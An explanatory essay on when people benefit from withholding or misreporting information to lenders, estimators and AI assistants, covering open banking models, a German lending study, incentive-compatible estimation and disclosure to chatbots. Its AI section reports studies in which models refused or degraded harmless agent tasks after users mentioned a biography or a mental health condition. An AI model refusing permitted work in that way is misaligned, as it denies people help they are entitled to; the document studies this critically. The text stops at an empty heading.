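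A lender that can't tell safer applicants from riskier ones has to charge them all the same rate. Suppose half of thin-file applicants have a 4% chance of default and half have a 16% chance. Loans last a year, defaulters repay nothing, and the lender has no other costs. The lender could break even on the safer half alone by charging 4.2% interest, but it has to charge the mixed group 11.1%. If that rate drives away some of the safer applicants, the average risk rises and the lender has to raise the rate further.

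Some lenders limit the problem by starting with a small loan or taking a deposit that covers the loss, while others refuse to lend. Many state insurance laws offer neutral treatment for missing credit records, but lending law has no general equivalent, and Regulation B's sample form lists "no credit file" as a reason for refusal.

### When borrowers control their bank data

Open banking lets customers instruct their bank to send their account data to another company. This could help borrowers with little credit history prove that they are good risks. But a model by Zhiguo He and colleagues shows that it can leave all borrowers worse off, even when sharing is voluntary.

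The model has two lenders. One is a traditional bank with transaction data, and the other is a fintech, an online lender with better software but little data. Good borrowers always repay, and bad borrowers repay nothing. Each lender runs its own test, which good borrowers always pass and bad borrowers sometimes fail. The bank's test catches more bad borrowers at first, but the fintech's test becomes the better one if a borrower shares their bank data. Both lenders can see who has shared, and some borrowers never share because they value privacy.

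Neither lender sees the other's test result, so a borrower may accept one lender's offer only because the other refused to lend. Economists call this problem the winner's curse. It hurts the lender with the weaker test more, so that lender turns away some applicants who passed its test. The lender with the stronger test is then sometimes the only one making an offer, and can charge more.

Let $x_s$ and $x_w$ be the shares of bad borrowers that the stronger and weaker tests catch, $\tau$ the number of good borrowers for each bad one, and $\bar r$ the highest rate a lender may charge. The weaker lender turns away a share $\varphi$ of those who pass its test:

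$$\varphi=\frac{x_s}{\dfrac{\tau\bar r}{1-x_w}-1+x_s}.$$

Lenders vary their rates unpredictably, because the other lender could undercut any fixed rate. With $r_0=(1-x_w)/\tau$, good borrowers pay on average

$$r_0+(\bar r-r_0)\,\varphi.$$

Here $r_0$ is the rate at which the weaker lender would break even if it won every applicant who passed its test. The more applicants it turns away, the closer the average comes to the maximum. A bad borrower gets a loan with probability $1-x_s\,[x_w+(1-x_w)\varphi]$.

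This example assumes 8,500 good borrowers, 1,000 bad ones, and the lenders from the paper's numerical analysis. The bank identifies 40% of bad borrowers. The fintech identifies 35% without bank data and 80% with it. The maximum interest rate is 36%. The example also assumes that 2% of borrowers never share their bank data.

The other good borrowers, 8,330 of them, all share. Bad borrowers have to choose between a tougher test and the suspicion that falls on silence, and they share until both options give them the same chance of a loan. In this case 907 share. The people who stay silent are then 170 good borrowers and 93 bad ones, so 35% of them are bad, compared with 11% of all borrowers. The formulas give these results:

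| | Before open banking | Everyone must share | Voluntary: those who share | Voluntary: those who don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate for good borrowers | 10.4% | 11.8% | 11.0% | 36.0% |
| Chance of a loan for bad borrowers | 83% | 60% | 61% | 61% |

Voluntary sharing leaves every borrower worse off than before open banking. Good borrowers who share pay more because the gap between the two lenders' tests has grown from 5 percentage points to 40. Before open banking, the weaker lender risked lending to 260 bad borrowers who passed its test but failed the other lender's. The bank is now the weaker lender for people who share, and it faces 435 such borrowers, so it competes less and the fintech charges more.

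A good borrower who refused to share information would see their rate rise from 11.0% to 36.0%. The fintech would need to charge 35.6% to break even on the group that doesn't share, so it almost never makes them an offer, and the bank can charge them close to the maximum. No good borrower therefore gains by refusing. The outcome in which nobody shares is also stable, but only if lenders would be suspicious of anyone who did.

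The lenders now make 608 bad loans instead of 835, but good borrowers receive none of the savings. With loans of $1,000 each, the two lenders' combined profit rises from about $50,000 to $367,000, and nearly all of it goes to the fintech. No borrower gains by withholding information in this market, because good borrowers lose by it and bad borrowers are indifferent. Removing the incentive to withhold therefore does not guarantee that borrowers benefit.

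The result depends on how much the data help the fintech. If the data raised its detection rate to only 45%, good borrowers who shared would pay 9.7%, less than before, although those who did not share would still pay 21.5%. He et al. also find that at least some borrowers benefit if several fintechs have similar abilities. They consider the harmful outcome most likely where few people care about privacy, as with small business loans, and where credit scores are not high. Dosis and Lashkar (2025) likewise find that full data sharing can reduce welfare, using a model in which the bank screens borrowers by asking for collateral.

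### Borrowers who shared their data in Germany

Nam's *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing* studies 2.3 million people who applied to Auxmoney, a large German online lender, between 2018 and 2022. Before getting a decision, applicants could let the lender see four months of bank transactions. On the form, the lender told them the average discount for sharing but warned that the data could lead to a refusal or a higher rate.

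Only 8% shared, though the proportion grew to more than a quarter of applications by the end of the period. Nam matched each person who shared with one who did not, based on age, income, credit score, year and application channel. A second comparison used 6,380 people who applied more than once on the same day, first without sharing and then with sharing. The table shows the changes associated with sharing, in percentage points.

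| Credit score | Approval: matched people | Approval: same person | Interest rate: matched people | Interest rate: same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–D (best) | +1.5 | +3.5 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| E–G | +8.5 | +9.3 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| H–K | +11.7 | +9.2 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| L–M (worst) | +3.8 | +4.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

Approval gaps between applications with and without shared information are about as large when the same person submits both, so differences between people probably explain little of them. In the same comparison, the interest rate gap shrinks by a quarter to a half in the top three groups, which suggests that people who share would have got somewhat better rates anyway. The comparison is rough because people who apply twice in a day are unusual. Many presumably disliked their first result and tried sharing because they expected it to help.

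That expectation is a form of selection that neither comparison removes. The results show what sharing did for people who chose it, and someone with gambling losses in their account could expect to gain much less. In the top three score groups, borrowers who shared were 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points less likely to default than matched borrowers who had not. Some of this difference may arise because the lender used the data to choose whom to approve, and because loans at lower rates are easier to repay. Among borrowers charged the same rate, sharing made no significant difference to defaults. Nam takes this as a sign that the lender used the data to price risk and not to find out how high a rate each borrower would tolerate.

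People with poor credit scores were more likely to share. This can still fit the unraveling argument, because someone who is a good risk despite a poor score has a lot to gain by sharing, including the loan itself. Nam adds that scores predict default less accurately for this group, with an average squared error of 0.107 in the lowest group and 0.038 in the highest. This evidence is weak because a higher default rate alone could account for the difference. If a share $p$ of a group defaults, even a forecast that gives everyone the group's actual default rate has an average squared error of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.038 when 4% default and 0.106 when 12% do.

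Auxmoney applicants who withheld information faced only a small penalty. When the share of similar applicants who disclosed rose by 10 percentage points, the approval rate for the rest fell by 0.1 percentage points. This is compatible with the model by He and colleagues, in which the penalty is severe only when almost every good borrower shares, because most good borrowers at Auxmoney still did not. If sharing becomes normal, the penalty will probably grow, and it will fall more heavily on older people and women, who were less likely to share.

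### The US rule in late 2026

As of late 2026, the United States had no enforceable federal open-banking rule. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law, requires financial institutions to give customers their account data on request, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. The CFPB completed a rule in October 2024. It would have required banks and card issuers to send the data for free to any company the customer authorized, according to Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB’s Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking*.

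Banking organizations sued, and a federal court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the agency reconsiders it. When the first compliance deadline passed on April 1, 2026, the rule existed "on paper, but not in practice", according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026). In August the CFPB sent a new proposal for White House review, usually one of the last steps before publication for comment, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026).

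The main dispute is over fees for access to customer data. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the CFPB is moving to let banks charge other companies for access. Experts quoted in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) expect either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on the fees. He et al. argue that if banks may sell customer data freely, a bank is most willing to sell when sharing is most likely to hurt borrowers. The bank loses business to a better-informed rival, so a sale makes sense only if the two lenders' combined profit rises. Fees that only cover a bank's costs would not create this incentive.

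Americans can share bank data through private arrangements such as UltraFICO, a score that exists only for borrowers who opt in. But some people have no practical way to share. Shah (2026), in *40 million Americans are unnecessarily locked out of open banking*, points out that these systems identify customers by their online banking passwords, which excludes anyone who doesn't bank online. If lenders come to treat unshared data as a bad sign, these people will be penalized even though they did not choose to withhold it.

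### Incomplete applications and reasons for refusal

Regulation B also governs how US lenders handle incomplete applications. A lender that has too little information to decide may deny the application for that reason, or it may send a notice that lists what is missing and sets a deadline. If the applicant doesn't reply, the lender need not consider the application further. Applicants therefore gain nothing by leaving out information the lender insists on.

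A lender that has enough information to decide may score an incomplete application, and applicants can then benefit from withholding information. If the lender refuses the application, the official commentary on Regulation B does not allow it to give missing information as the reason. This is a problem for a lender whose model lowers scores for blank fields, because the commentary also requires the reasons to relate to factors the model actually scored.

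Applicants who are refused credit have a right to know the specific main reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The commentary suggests giving no more than four reasons. A lender can name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

Applicants can learn what to leave out even from reasons this brief. The applicant in the opening example, refused because of a second score of 40, would receive a notice naming that score. They could then leave it blank at another lender with a similar model and get the loan. If a form has 20 optional fields, a notice naming four of them reduces the combinations of blanks to try from more than a million to 15.

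Several things limit this kind of learning. Many of the reasons lenders give for denials concern the credit file, which the applicant cannot edit. A lender has to keep applications for 25 months, so it can compare a second application with the first. Each new application may also leave an inquiry on the file, and several inquiries can lower the applicant's score.

Giving vaguer reasons for a refusal would make withholding harder, but it would also keep honest applicants from spotting errors or discrimination. A lender with a truthful classifier can explain a refusal in full without encouraging applicants to withhold information.

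## When the system shares the user's goal

Loan applicants hide bad news because they want the loan, whether or not they are likely to repay it. Someone who asks a program to choose a song or calculate a drug dose wants the program to get it right. Even so, Eliaz and Spiegler show in *The Model Selection Curse* that this person can sometimes do better by answering the program's questions falsely, because programs routinely leave out of their models any trait that seems to make little difference.

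### One trait and two past patients

Suppose a patient either smokes ($x=1$) or does not ($x=0$). The ideal dose of a drug is $\beta_0$ for non-smokers and $\beta_0+\beta_1$ for smokers, but the program doesn't know these numbers. It has one record from a past patient of each kind, and each record contains a random error that is zero on average:

$$y_0=\beta_0+\varepsilon_0,\qquad y_1=\beta_0+\beta_1+\varepsilon_1.$$

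The program chooses its estimates $b_0$ and $b_1$ to minimize

$$(y_0-b_0)^2+(y_1-b_0-b_1)^2+c_0\,\mathbf 1[b_1\neq 0].$$

The squared terms measure how badly the estimates fit the records. The last term is a penalty of $c_0$ for using the trait at all. Without this penalty, the model would fit both records perfectly, including their errors, and would often predict badly for new patients. The program keeps the trait only if $(y_1-y_0)^2\ge 2c_0$, in which case each group gets the dose in its own record. Otherwise everyone gets the average of the two records.

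The new patient reports $r$, which is 0 or 1, and receives a dose of $b_0+b_1r$. The patient wants to minimize the squared distance between this dose and the ideal dose, and has to choose a report without seeing the records.

The patient's report affects the dose only if the program keeps the trait, so the patient should consider only samples in which it does. In those samples, the two records are far apart, often because one of them is badly wrong. The problem resembles the winner's curse in lending.

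### An example with numbers

Let the ideal dose be 10 units for non-smokers and 11 for smokers, so that $\beta_1=1$. Each record is 1 unit too low with probability 3/4 and 3 units too high with probability 1/4. If $c_0=8$, the program keeps the trait when the records differ by at least 4.

| Non-smoker's record | Smoker's record | Probability | Trait in the model? | Dose for an honest smoker | Dose for a smoker who denies it |
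|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 9/16 | no | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 13 | 14 | 1/16 | no | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 13 | 10 | 3/16 | no | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 9 | 14 | 3/16 | yes | 14 | 9 |

Only the last row affects the choice. In that row, an honest smoker gets 3 units too much, a squared error of 9, while a smoker who denies it gets 2 units too little, a squared error of 4. Over all four rows, lying lowers a smoker's average squared error from 3.39 to 2.45. Non-smokers do better by telling the truth, because it brings them within 1 unit of their ideal dose in the last row.

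With these errors, smokers gain by lying for any $c_0$ above 0.5 and up to 12.5, so the example doesn't depend on a finely chosen penalty. The penalty is still reasonable, because it lowers the average squared error from 3 to 2.45 if half of all patients smoke and everyone is honest. But non-smokers get all of the benefit, and honest smokers do worse than they would without a penalty.

### When honesty is best

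One formula covers the cases in which the problem disappears. For a smoker, the squared error from telling the truth minus the squared error from lying is

$$b_1\,(\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1-\beta_1).$$

In the last row of the table, the expression is $5\times(-1+3-1)=5$, the difference between 9 and 4. Honesty is best if the expression is zero or less on average.

If the records contain no errors, it reduces to $-b_1\beta_1$. The estimate $b_1$ is zero or has the same sign as $\beta_1$, so a lie never helps.

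If there is no penalty, the average is $-\beta_1^2$, so lying always makes the user worse off on average unless the trait makes no difference. Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Estimators* that this result requires equally many records for each group. Suppose the program has one smoker's record and the average of four non-smokers' records. An honest smoker then has an average squared error of 3, while one who denies smoking has $1+\tfrac34=1.75$, because the larger group's dose is wrong for the smoker by 1 unit but is estimated much more reliably. Members of small groups may often benefit from lying in this way, even without a penalty or unusual errors.

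If errors are symmetric, meaning as likely to be too high as too low by any given amount, honesty is best at any penalty. A wide gap between the records is then as likely to come from a non-smoker's record that is too low as from a smoker's record that is too high. The errors cancel on average, so the outcome depends on the trait's real effect.

Real errors are often lopsided. In the 2018 paper's example, past patients received a stroke drug late. Delay weakens the drug, so their records overstate the dose that a promptly treated patient needs. Most delays are short but a few are very long, so a few of the recorded doses are far too high. In numerical calculations with errors of this kind, a false report also helped in some cases.

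### Blanks and deleted cookies

These results concern misreporting, but leaving an answer blank has the same effect if the system treats the blank as a "no". In Eliaz and Spiegler's cookie example, deleting the cookie changes a 1 to a 0. Leaving a box unticked on a "tick all that apply" form does the same. The equivalence holds in only one direction, since users can't easily create a cookie for a site they never visited.

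If the program instead fills in a blank with an average, halfway between smoker and non-smoker, withholding can work better than lying. In the last row of the table, a smoker who skips the question gets 11.5 units, only half a unit too much. Smokers who skip it have an average squared error of 1.75 over all rows, compared with 2.45 for lying and 3.39 for answering honestly. Non-smokers still do best by answering. The advantage of skipping would disappear if the program later learned that only smokers do it and started treating a blank as a "yes".

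A truthful classifier would not solve this problem because it is designed for people who all want the highest score. These patients want the right dose, which may be higher or lower than the one they would get by withholding information.

### Whether more data cure the problem

Two records are very few, so the authors also let the number of records per group grow without limit while keeping the penalty per record fixed. With errors of $-1$ and $d$ that are zero on average, smokers still gain by lying if

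$$\beta_1<\frac{c_0}{\sqrt{2c_0}+\dfrac{2d}{d-1}}.$$

For $d=3$ and $c_0=8$ the right-hand side is $8/7$, or about 1.14, so the lie still helps when $\beta_1=1$. In very large samples that lead the program to keep the trait, the smokers' average record is about 2.1 units too high and the non-smokers' is about 0.9 too low. An honest smoker then gets 2.1 units too much, while a smoker who lies gets 1.9 units too little.

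However, such samples become extremely rare as the number of records per group grows. With ten records per group, the program in the example would keep the trait about three times in 100,000. The average gain from lying, measured in squared error, falls from 0.94 with one record per group to about 0.00005 with ten. Eliaz and Spiegler reply that small gains can add up for someone who follows the same policy, such as deleting cookies, in many separate interactions. In principle they can, but at this rate it would take almost 20,000 decisions to match the average gain from a single decision with one record per group.

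### Several traits

With more traits, honesty may not be the user's best choice even when the records are exact or the errors are symmetric. Eliaz and Spiegler (2022), in *On incentive-compatible estimators*, find that this can happen with three traits when there are no errors, and with two when the errors are normally distributed.

Suppose the program keeps any trait whose effect is at least 4 units in either direction. One trait raises the ideal dose by 4.1 units, and two others lower it by 3.9 each. The program has exact estimates of all three effects but drops the two smaller ones. If each dropped trait was present in half of past patients, the two traits lower the average recorded dose by 3.9 units in total, and the program applies this reduction to everyone. A patient with none of the traits therefore gets 3.9 units too little. If the patient falsely claims the first trait, the dose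 rises by 4.1 units and ends up only 0.2 above the ideal.

The 2022 paper also shows when deleting cookies helps. Suppose a news site tracks 30 cookies, each of which raises a reader's ideal share of sports stories by 1 percentage point from a base of 20%. Because of the penalty, the site estimates each effect at only half a point on average. A reader with five cookies wants 25% sports but gets an average of 30%, because the small estimates move every reader's share toward that of the typical reader, who has 15 cookies. Deleting all five lowers the average to 27.5%. In this example, deleting all their cookies helps readers with fewer than ten and hurts those with more.

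One remedy in the 2018 paper is to split the records in half, use one half to decide which traits to keep, and use the other to estimate their effects without a penalty. This works with a single trait because the errors that made the trait look important do not enter the estimate, though each estimate uses only half of the data. The method doesn't help in the three-trait example, although the paper presents it as a general solution. The records in that example have no errors, so splitting them changes nothing, and the dropped traits still distort the dose.

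### What Lasso needs

Lasso is a popular method for data with many traits. It charges for the size of each estimate instead of charging a fixed amount for using a trait. With $n$ past users it minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(y_i-\sum_j X_{ij}b_j\Big)^2+2\lambda\sum_j|b_j|.$$

Analysts usually lower $\lambda$ as the sample grows. Caner and Eliaz (2021), in *Non-Manipulable Machine Learning*, prove that Lasso is incentive-compatible in large samples if two conditions hold:

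$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{P^{1/16}}{\sqrt s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln p}{n}}\;M_X\,M_L\to 0.$$

Here $p$ is the number of traits and $s$ is the number that really matter. $P$ is the probability of an unrepresentative sample, in which chance errors or correlations are unusually large. $M_X$ and $M_L$ measure the typical size of a user's largest trait value and largest lie. The proof also assumes that no trait nearly duplicates others and that extreme values are not too common.

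The first condition sets a lower limit on the penalty, even though penalties caused the problem in the earlier examples. If $\lambda$ falls too fast, the model includes many irrelevant traits, and a user who expects this can gain by reporting zero for them. The second condition requires few relevant traits and many past users. Estimates that are close to the truth in almost every sample are not enough, because large errors in the remaining few can still dominate the average. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Caner and Eliaz (2024), in *Should Humans Lie to Machines?*, extend the result to a class of nonlinear models.

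The 2021 paper also reports simulations in which honest reporting always gave a lower error than lying. With 400 past users and 500 traits, 20 of them relevant, an honest user had an average squared error of 24.36. Overstating every trait by 5 raised it to 334.01, and overstating every trait by 0.2 raised it to 24.73. A user might find a better lie than adding the same amount to every trait. Predictions for honest users were also poor. Reporting zero for every trait would have given an error of about 33.3, so the model removed only about a quarter of the error that comes from knowing nothing about the user. One reason is that $\lambda$ never fell below 1.04 in these simulations, however large the sample. The theorem is also of little use for samples of this size, since $s^{3/2}\sqrt{\ln p/n}$ is about 11 here, far from zero.

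An operator cannot tell from the reports alone whether users are honest. For example, if half of all users have a trait and everyone lies about it, half will still report having it.

### When goals only partly agree

Many systems share their users' goals only in part. In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) study a user who chooses what data to give a learner whose goals differ somewhat from the user's. The learner can't verify the data, but it knows about the conflict and interprets the data with that in mind.

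Suppose a shopping site decides what share of its results to give to other companies' products. If it knew a user's data, it would choose a share $w$, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The user would prefer $w+b$, where $b=0.1$. If the site believed exact reports, every user would exaggerate by 0.1, so the site cannot believe them.

In the most informative equilibrium, users reveal only whether $w$ is below or above 0.3, and the site responds with a share of 0.15 or 0.65. A user with $w=0.3$ wants 0.4, exactly halfway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either report. Everyone below 0.3 prefers the lower share and everyone above prefers the higher one. In general, the number of intervals $n$ is the largest whole number for which $2bn(n-1)<1$, and the cutoffs are

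$$t_i=\frac in-2b\,i\,(n-i).$$

If $b$ is 1/4 or more, only one interval remains and the report has no influence.

Here the user's average squared loss is 0.041, compared with 0.093 if the site ignored all reports. It would be 0.010 if users told the exact truth and the site took their reports at face value. Both sides would gain from this, but users cannot commit to telling the truth. They stay vague because, unlike the sellers with certificates, they cannot prove what they report.

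The user and the system may disagree about only some of a model's settings. If the disputed settings are statistically independent of the others, there is an equilibrium in which users are vague only about those and report truthfully on the rest.

Aryal and colleagues tested their method with two kinds of model on four datasets, including loan and school admission data. They varied the degree of conflict and compared the results with those of a learner that ignores the user's report. Users gained on average in all eight combinations of model and dataset, though in the weakest case they gained in only half of the trials. The tests suggest that carefully vague data are better than no communication, but do not show how they compare with plain honesty.

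### Whether anyone would reason this way

Few patients will work out which errors would lead a program to keep a trait. In the experiment by Hagenbach and Salas, people struggled with much simpler choices about what to hide. Eliaz and Spiegler accept that users may not be so sophisticated. They interpret their result as a statement about the user's welfare, meaning that the user would be better off misreporting, given how the program works. Firms could also sell advice on how to misreport, as they already sell advice to websites that want to rank higher in search results.

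This reply answers the objection about psychology, but not the problem of knowing when the advice applies. The authors call a procedure incentive-compatible only if honesty is best for every belief a user might hold about the traits' effects, so a single belief that favors lying disqualifies it. To see a reason to lie, the smoker in the example needs to know that smoking changes the ideal dose by less than 2 units and that past records are occasionally far too high. Users who know less have less reason to lie. The 2022 paper proves that honesty is best for anyone who thinks each trait is equally likely to raise or lower the ideal result and whose beliefs about the traits are independent. The proof assumes normally distributed errors and equally many records of every kind of user.

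A user who gets many results from the same system can replace this knowledge with trial and error, for example by deleting cookies to see whether recommendations improve. A patient who needs one dose of a drug can't run that test, and so has little basis for expecting a lie to help.

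## What people tell AI assistants about themselves

People who write to ChatGPT or Claude decide how much to reveal about their health, age, job or family, whereas a medical form asks every patient the same questions. They usually want a good answer, but they may withhold a fact because the assistant might give a worse answer if it knew, or because other people might later use the record of the conversation against them.

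A developer can change a model so that it no longer gives worse answers to users who disclose information about themselves, but a court or a hostile relative could still read the chat.

### A mental health condition in an agent's instructions

Researchers can test whether a personal fact worsens a model's answers by sending the same request with and without it. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Caglar Yildirim did this with eight models working as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The 176 tasks come from AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks and their harmless versions.

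Each model attempted the harmless tasks under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task. In the second, the task followed a short biography of a project coordinator who reads, watches movies and occasionally travels. In the third, the same biography ended with the sentence "I have a mental health condition." GPT-4o scored the results against a list of requirements for each task.

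GPT-5.2 scored 62.3% with no biography, 55.7% with the plain biography and 51.9% with the disclosure. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.5%, 50.7% and 44.6%. The table shows the changes for all eight models in percentage points.

| Model | Score: adding the plain biography | Score: then adding the disclosure | Refusals: adding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −8.8 | −6.2 | +18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −9.6 | −3.2 | +13.1 |
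| GPT-5.2 | −6.6 | −3.8 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.1 | −5.0 | +4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −4.0 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.4 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +1.4 | −3.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

The plain biography contains nothing sensitive and is irrelevant to the tasks, yet it caused most of the drop for Opus, Haiku, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A GPT-5.2 user would gain 3.8 points by leaving out only the sentence about mental health and 10.4 points by leaving out the whole biography.

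The added sentence had modest effects, and none was statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for testing several models. But all eight were negative, averaging about 3 points. If the sentence made no difference and the models' errors were independent, all eight effects would have the same sign less than 1% of the time. The models worked on the same tasks, however, so their errors are partly shared and the evidence is weaker than if they were independent.

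Refusals explain some of the losses. Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no biography, 38.1% with a plain biography and 46.0% when the disclosure was added. These tasks are harmless versions of malicious ones, so they resemble requests that models learn to refuse, and the losses would probably be smaller on everyday errands. The same caution also has a benefit, because all eight models refused more of the malicious tasks when the prompt included the biography and disclosure.

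The experiment doesn't show why the sentence matters. A model may treat it as a sign that the user is vulnerable, certain words may trigger a safety filter, or the extra text may distract the model from its instructions. Stigma is another possibility. In a small follow-up with three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect. Newer models have replaced the ones in the experiment, so the effects may now differ in size.

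### Identity and distress

Many people also ask chatbots for mental health support, and there a disclosure seems to affect refusals less. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took about 1,300 social media posts by people in distress, most of whom expressed suicidal thoughts or described self-harm. They began each post with a sentence stating the writer's identity and collected answers from six models. The sentence named one of nine marginalized identities, such as gay, Black, disabled or immigrant, or one of four majority identities, such as straight or White.

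Refusal rates for the two groups differed by at most 2 percentage points in all but one comparison, and no model refused marginalized writers more often. The models also recognized the risk of suicide and pointed to crisis services about equally often for both groups.

Some models explained the distress differently depending on the identity stated in the post. Gemini 3.8 Flash suggested that the writer's identity was a cause in 4.6% of answers for marginalized identities on one set of posts and 8.7% on another, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities. For immigrants, the figures were 14% and 34%. One writer was worried about rent, a relationship and the aftermath of surgery. The model's answer mentioned "financial worries" when the added sentence described the writer as White, but replaced these with "your immigration status" when it described the writer as an immigrant.

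An immigrant with money troubles would have got a more accurate answer by not mentioning immigration. Other users, though, could miss referrals by withholding such details. Between 15% and 28% of answers to LGBTQ+ writers recommended a service for LGBTQ+ people, usually a helpline, which the models would have had little reason to suggest without the disclosure. Immigrants had the most to lose from disclosing, and they were also among those with the least to gain, since fewer than 3% of answers to them recommended a service for immigrants.

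These results may overstate the problem in real conversations. Goel and colleagues excluded posts that already mentioned the writer's identity, so the added sentence was never related to the rest of the message. People often mention an identity because it matters to their question, and ignoring it would make the answer worse. When the researchers gave the models instructions written with a clinician, fewer than 1% of answers blamed the writer's identity. The instructions also made the models less likely to discuss identity at all, which would be a loss for someone who wanted to talk about it.

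*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ChatGPT 5.3. The researchers asked it 50 real questions about mental health, each in three versions: with no stated identity, as a straight person and as an LGBTQIA+ person. ChatGPT never refused to answer. It mentioned the person's identity in response to 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions, compared with 2 of the 50 straight ones, and in nine cases it dwelt on the identity more than the question required. For example, it told a gay man who asked why he could no longer laugh that many gay men use humor "as a social shield".

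The practical advice was mostly the same in all versions. In one exception, a lesbian mother asked how to help her severely depressed daughter, and ChatGPT comforted her and offered to share practical strategies but did not give any. The researchers asked every question three times and counted a behavior if it appeared in any of the three answers, so a user who asks once would see these problems less often.

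Even if disclosure seldom causes a refusal, a refusal can harm someone seeking support. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who use language models for support and 21 mental health professionals. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated example refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07. Respondents expected the effects over days or longer (4.07) to be better than the immediate effects (3.49).

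The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly share bad experiences, and the survey did not compare people who disclosed something with people who withheld it. But someone who describes a symptom and is then refused help has an obvious reason to reveal less next time.

### When the fuller answer is the harmful one

A refusal can also protect the person who made the disclosure. For *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on 11,712 prompts about food. Each prompt combined a request with a context in which users described themselves or their situation. When both were ordinary, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 never refused outright, and Gemma 2 did so 5% of the time. When an ordinary request followed a context that the researchers considered risky, outright refusals rose to 46% for both Qwen and Llama and 94% for Gemma.

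The risky contexts include honest statements about having an eating disorder but also misleading ones, so the figures do not isolate the effect of honesty. They do show that models respond to what users reveal about themselves as well as to what users request.

A clinician who specializes in eating disorders, one of the paper's authors, rated 268 of the answers. For ordinary requests in risky contexts, the clinician judged 91% of the answers in which Qwen gave advice to be unsafe, and 67% of those from Llama, but rated every outright refusal safe. Each group contained only about 20 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between advice and refusals is too large to ignore.

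Someone who hides an eating disorder is therefore more likely to get the diet advice they asked for, and that advice may harm them. Hiding it can count as beneficial if $f(x)$ measures how fully the model answers, but it can be a serious mistake if $f(x)$ measures the person's health. This differs from the loan example, where the applicant who hides a score does want the loan.

Refusing everyone who discloses an eating disorder is a poor rule because it teaches people to hide the fact that would make the advice safer. The clinicians whom Pucci and colleagues consulted warned that refusal alone is not enough and that a good answer balances safety with empathy. If people who disclosed the disorder received useful support, they would have less reason to hide it. Hiding it also does not guarantee safe advice. Even when both the context and the request were ordinary, a clinician judged unsafe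 about 30% of the answers in which Gemma and Llama gave advice.

### Age limits and weaker models

Some rules give users a reason to withhold information because enforcement depends on what users admit. Anthropic, which develops Claude, requires users of its consumer app to be at least 18. In late 2025 it said that it flagged conversations in which users said they were under 18 and disabled the accounts it confirmed as belonging to minors. Teenagers who mention their age can therefore lose access that they might have kept by not mentioning it. Anthropic was also working on ways to recognize less direct signs of age.

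OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but gives them a more restricted version. It has built a system that estimates age from how people use their accounts, and it applies the teenage version when the estimate is uncertain. Adults misclassified as teenagers can prove their age.

Estimating users' ages reduces the incentive for minors to withhold theirs but does not remove it. Suppose 1,000 people never state their age, and 100 of them are minors. If the system catches 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it restricts 80 minors and 45 adults. The other 20 minors get the adult version because they didn't state their age. A stricter system might catch 95% of the minors but flag 20% of the adults. Only 5 minors would then get the adult version, but 180 adults would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions.

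The only way to remove the reward completely is to treat everyone as a minor until they prove otherwise, which is the same logic as a truthful classifier. It has the same drawback, since adults who have no identity documents, or do not want to show them to an AI company, would get the teenage version.

Providers have legal reasons to be strict. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Many of their claims resemble those that Meta settled in August in a case about teenagers and social media. A company facing such suits will worry more about failing to restrict a minor than about restricting an adult by mistake.

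Under a related rule, a weaker model handles requests that a filter flags as risky. Users gain nothing by hiding facts about themselves if the filter assesses only the request, but they may get a better model by leaving out personal details, such as an illness, if those can also trigger the filter.

If a filter sends some messages containing a personal detail to a weaker model, whether users benefit from withholding the detail depends on how much it improves the answer. Suppose the stronger model is right 90% of the time without the detail and 95% with it, while the weaker model is right 85% of the time with it. If the filter sends a share $r$ of the messages containing the detail to the weaker model, users who disclose it get a correct answer $95-10r$ percent of the time. Disclosing then gives better accuracy than withholding only if $r$ is below one half. There is little public evidence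 on how often real filters react to personal details, so this risk is inferred from the design rather than documented.

A provider could remove the reward for withholding personal details by never giving users a worse model because of what they reveal. This seems right for an illness or a disability. It is harder to defend when users reveal that they intend to hurt someone, because that intention should limit the help they get. The people it is most important to stop also have the strongest reason to hide their purpose, so a provider can't rely on their candor alone.

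### What users lose by saying less

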